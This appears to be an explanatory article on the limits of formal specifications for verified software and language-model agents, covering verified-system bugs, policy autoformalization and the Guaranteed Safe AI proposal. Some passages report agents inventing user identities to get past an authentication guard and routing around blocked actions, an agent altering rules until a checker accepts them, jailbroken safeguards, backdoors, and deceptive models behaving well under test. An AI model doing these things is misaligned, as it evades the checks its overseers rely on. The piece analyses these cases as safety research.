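|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | none |
| Specification | 2 | no rule stopped a server from carrying out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | a build program overlooked a crash of the prover and reported that the code was correct |
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and memory | 11 | a server erased its old snapshot before saving the new one, and lost data if it crashed in between |

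The bugs in the last row came from wrong assumptions about the world. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumed a network that never loses or repeats a message, but its servers used a protocol that can do both. Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang.

The bug about repeated requests is a clear case of a missing rule. IronFleet contained code to discard repeats, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. If the request were a bank payment, a customer could pay twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider discarding repeats part of the property they had set out to prove. A customer who knew only that the software was "verified" would probably have assumed that the proof covered repeated requests.

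The other specification bug resembles a vacuous pass. One of Chapar's example programs should have checked that anyone who sees the post "Uploaded" can also see the photo. Instead, it established that the post said "Uploaded" and then checked that the post wasn't empty, which could never fail.

The zero in the first row is a success for verification. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in a one-year sample of bug reports from four unverified systems, though those systems were much larger, so the comparison isn't direct. Most of the remaining risk seems to lie at the edges of the proof, in components that typically had only a few hundred lines of code.

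They also tried two ways to find faults in a specification. The first used a tool that disables random pieces of a program and reruns the verifier, which is a coverage check for real code. In three parts of IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the handling of repeats without breaking the proof. The second was to prove something absurd by combining IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter. They proved that the counter could reach any value after a single operation, which someone who couldn't follow IronFleet's specification would still see is wrong.

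### Rules about what text means

Many of the harms a language-model agent can do depend on what a piece of text means, which is harder to specify than the fixed-format messages and files of a distributed system. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the examples of a genuine photograph from a different event and a genuine quotation without its qualifying sentence. A rule that forbids altered images or invented quotations would let both through. The survey also reports an objection by Chan and colleagues that a claim can follow logically from true premises and still mislead, because readers infer more than it states.

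Even researchers who test agents' safety rarely write down precise rules. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 sets of tests for agents and found that 61% gave no safety or security requirements. Another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Hong and colleagues considered working out the missing rules from the expected answers, but those answers often conflicted. In one set, a sales agent should refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a potential customer is "qualified", but should answer an almost identical question in another task, so no single rule fits both.

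Rules are much easier to write for agents with narrow jobs. Hong and colleagues studied 126 requirements for customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 (74%), and that 88 of those need only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. The other 33 concern things like tone, invented information and common sense. The share could differ in practice, because a language model wrote the medical requirements.

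Some of the 33 policies can be made checkable by changing their meaning. One policy forbids an agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would not be offered any. An airline might reasonably accept this known gap to get a rule it can enforce, but a similar gap would not be worth accepting in a rule about, say, recognising a medical emergency.

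### Translating a written policy

Many organisations already have written policies, so one shortcut is to have a language model translate them into logic. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists common translation errors. The table illustrates four of them with the policy "if an agent deletes a file, a user has approved deleting it".

| Error | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| Reversed direction | If a user has approved deleting a file, the agent deletes it. |
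| Wrong quantifier | A user has approved at least one of the agent's deletions. |
| Wrong negation | If an agent deletes a file, no user has approved deleting it. |
| Omission | (no rule about deletion) |

The first three rules are grammatical, so a verifier would accept them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The grammar was correct in 96.1% of cases, but the meaning was correct in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%.

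Newer models are better at translating mathematical statements into Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on this task, using GPT-5.2 to judge whether each translation had the right meaning. The share of translations that Lean accepted was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share judged to have the right meaning for one agent, but only 1.3 points higher for another system. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by the two models released after it, and a review found real errors in only 4 of them. So for the newest models, mistakes by the judge may be a bigger problem than mistakes in translation.

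In the same tests, letting the agent see Lean's error messages helped it produce more statements that Lean accepted, but nearly half of the additional statements had the wrong meaning. An agent that keeps changing a rule until the tool accepts it may therefore get rid of the error messages without correcting the mistake.

Policies are probably harder to translate than mathematics because they are often ambiguous. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to turn the 88 medical-records requirements from Hong and colleagues' study into access rules. A program rejected rules that were ungrammatical, contradictory or vacuous, and a language model judged whether the rest matched the policy. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs and counted how many the rules would have blocked.

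On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record. Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign that the rules cover more of the policy than earlier handwritten ones. They may be right, because the two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing, and the recorded agents may seldom have done either. But a single rule against writing anything would have blocked 100%. Without a measure of how often the blocking was correct, the results can't show whether the rules translate the policy thoroughly or are simply too strict. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections that are too strict.

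In a narrow but encouraging test, Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules for an online shop from the written policy. The rules included some unnecessary checks, but the agent scored exactly the same with either these or the handwritten rules, breaking no rules and completing 42% of the tasks. However, the test included only ordinary customers, so it might not have revealed a rule that was too weak to stop a fraudster.

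Some translation errors are easy to look for. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests checking that every requirement in the written policy has at least one formal rule, which would catch a missing rule but not a reversed one. According to *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025), no automated system can confirm with high certainty that a translation is correct, and finding no errors doesn't prove that it is. Kekatos and colleagues call the result of an unnoticed mistranslation a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not.

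Agents may also find gaps in the specification before people do. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely. They invented user identities to get past the authentication check, or found other unsafe routes when the guard blocked the direct one. This is a single study, and Agent-C did much better on similar tasks. Still, the study shows that a missing rule can matter more for an agent than for a pump, because the agent keeps trying alternatives.

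### Guaranteed safe AI

Despite these difficulties, some researchers want specifications to play a central part in AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. It should include every effect that matters for safety, and exaggerate the dangers where it can't be exact.
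- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Society should ideally decide this collectively.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. The certificate may be a proof, or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

For example, in the random process that either halves or grows by 30%, the world model is the odds and sizes of the two steps, and the specification is that the value stays below 2. The function x²/4 certifies that the risk of violating this specification is at most 25%.

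Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could give a model a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect without the trigger, and a deceptive system could behave well whenever it recognised a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building, where about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better theoretical understanding of engineering reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

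The main objection is that many of the harms people fear from advanced AI have neither an agreed definition nor a world model that could predict them. Bridge builders had both, since they could use physics as the world model and everybody agrees on what a collapse is. Proving that an assistant will never manipulate a voter would require defining manipulation and predicting how each message affects the voter's beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. The bugs in the verified distributed systems strengthen the objection, because skilled teams made wrong assumptions even about networks and disks, which are far simpler than people.

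Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with an incomplete or wrong specification. Developers can sometimes define harm for one particular use, such as a maximum dose for a medical device. They can use several specifications, or a probability distribution over specifications, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on a single definition. Where they can't find a proof, they can estimate a bound on the risk. The world model doesn't have to be accurate if its errors overstate the risk.

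Defining harm for one use at a time seems the most convincing of these, but it gives up on a guarantee for general-purpose agents. Using several specifications helps only if they don't all omit the same thing. A cautious world model has the same problem as the tank that never pumps. If any email might do harm under the model, only an agent that sends no email can get a certificate.

Testing, like verification, requires some idea of what counts as harm, but a person who reads a transcript can recognise a harm that nobody defined in advance, which a verifier can't do.

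In 2026, language-model agents still have nothing close to such a guarantee. Dantas and colleagues found no system that formally guarantees safety for an agent's whole task, and no approach that was sound, complete, scalable, faithful to people's meaning and useful all at once. They considered runtime monitoring the most mature method, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They rated the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very weak, so these conclusions could change quickly. The proposal works best where somebody has already written a good world model, such as the processor descriptions used in the proofs about code.

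### Can counterexamples reveal the gaps?

A counterexample can show that a rule is too strict. For example, the tank breaks the rule "never above 3" when it reaches level 4, even though level 4 is harmless. If a rule is too weak, there may be no counterexample, so an engineer has to look at runs that obey the rule instead.

Suppose the model checker may choose any pump settings, and the only rule is "never above 4". It might return a run in which the pump stays off and the tank stays empty, so the engineer adds the rule about supply. In the next run, the pump might switch on and off at every step, with the level going back and forth between 1 and 2. That obeys both rules but would soon wear out the motor, so she adds another rule. Surprising runs can help her write down requirements she had in mind but hadn't thought to mention.

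The method depends on her noticing what is wrong with each run, and it can show her only what the model contains. If the model contains only water levels and pump settings, she could look at a thousand runs and never think about whether the water is dirty. Neither a verifier nor a monitor can report a breach of a rule that nobody wrote. People discover these missing rules through complaints and accidents, or by thinking about possible harms before they look at the system's behaviour.

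Hazard analysis is a systematic way to do the latter. Analysts start from the losses people want to avoid and ask how the system might cause them. Hong and colleagues used an automated version to extend their rules for the medical-records assistant. It produced 5,138 candidate requirements, too many to manage, so they kept a random 4% for further work. A hospital couldn't safely discard the other 96% unread, so someone would have to review thousands of candidates and decide which ones matter.
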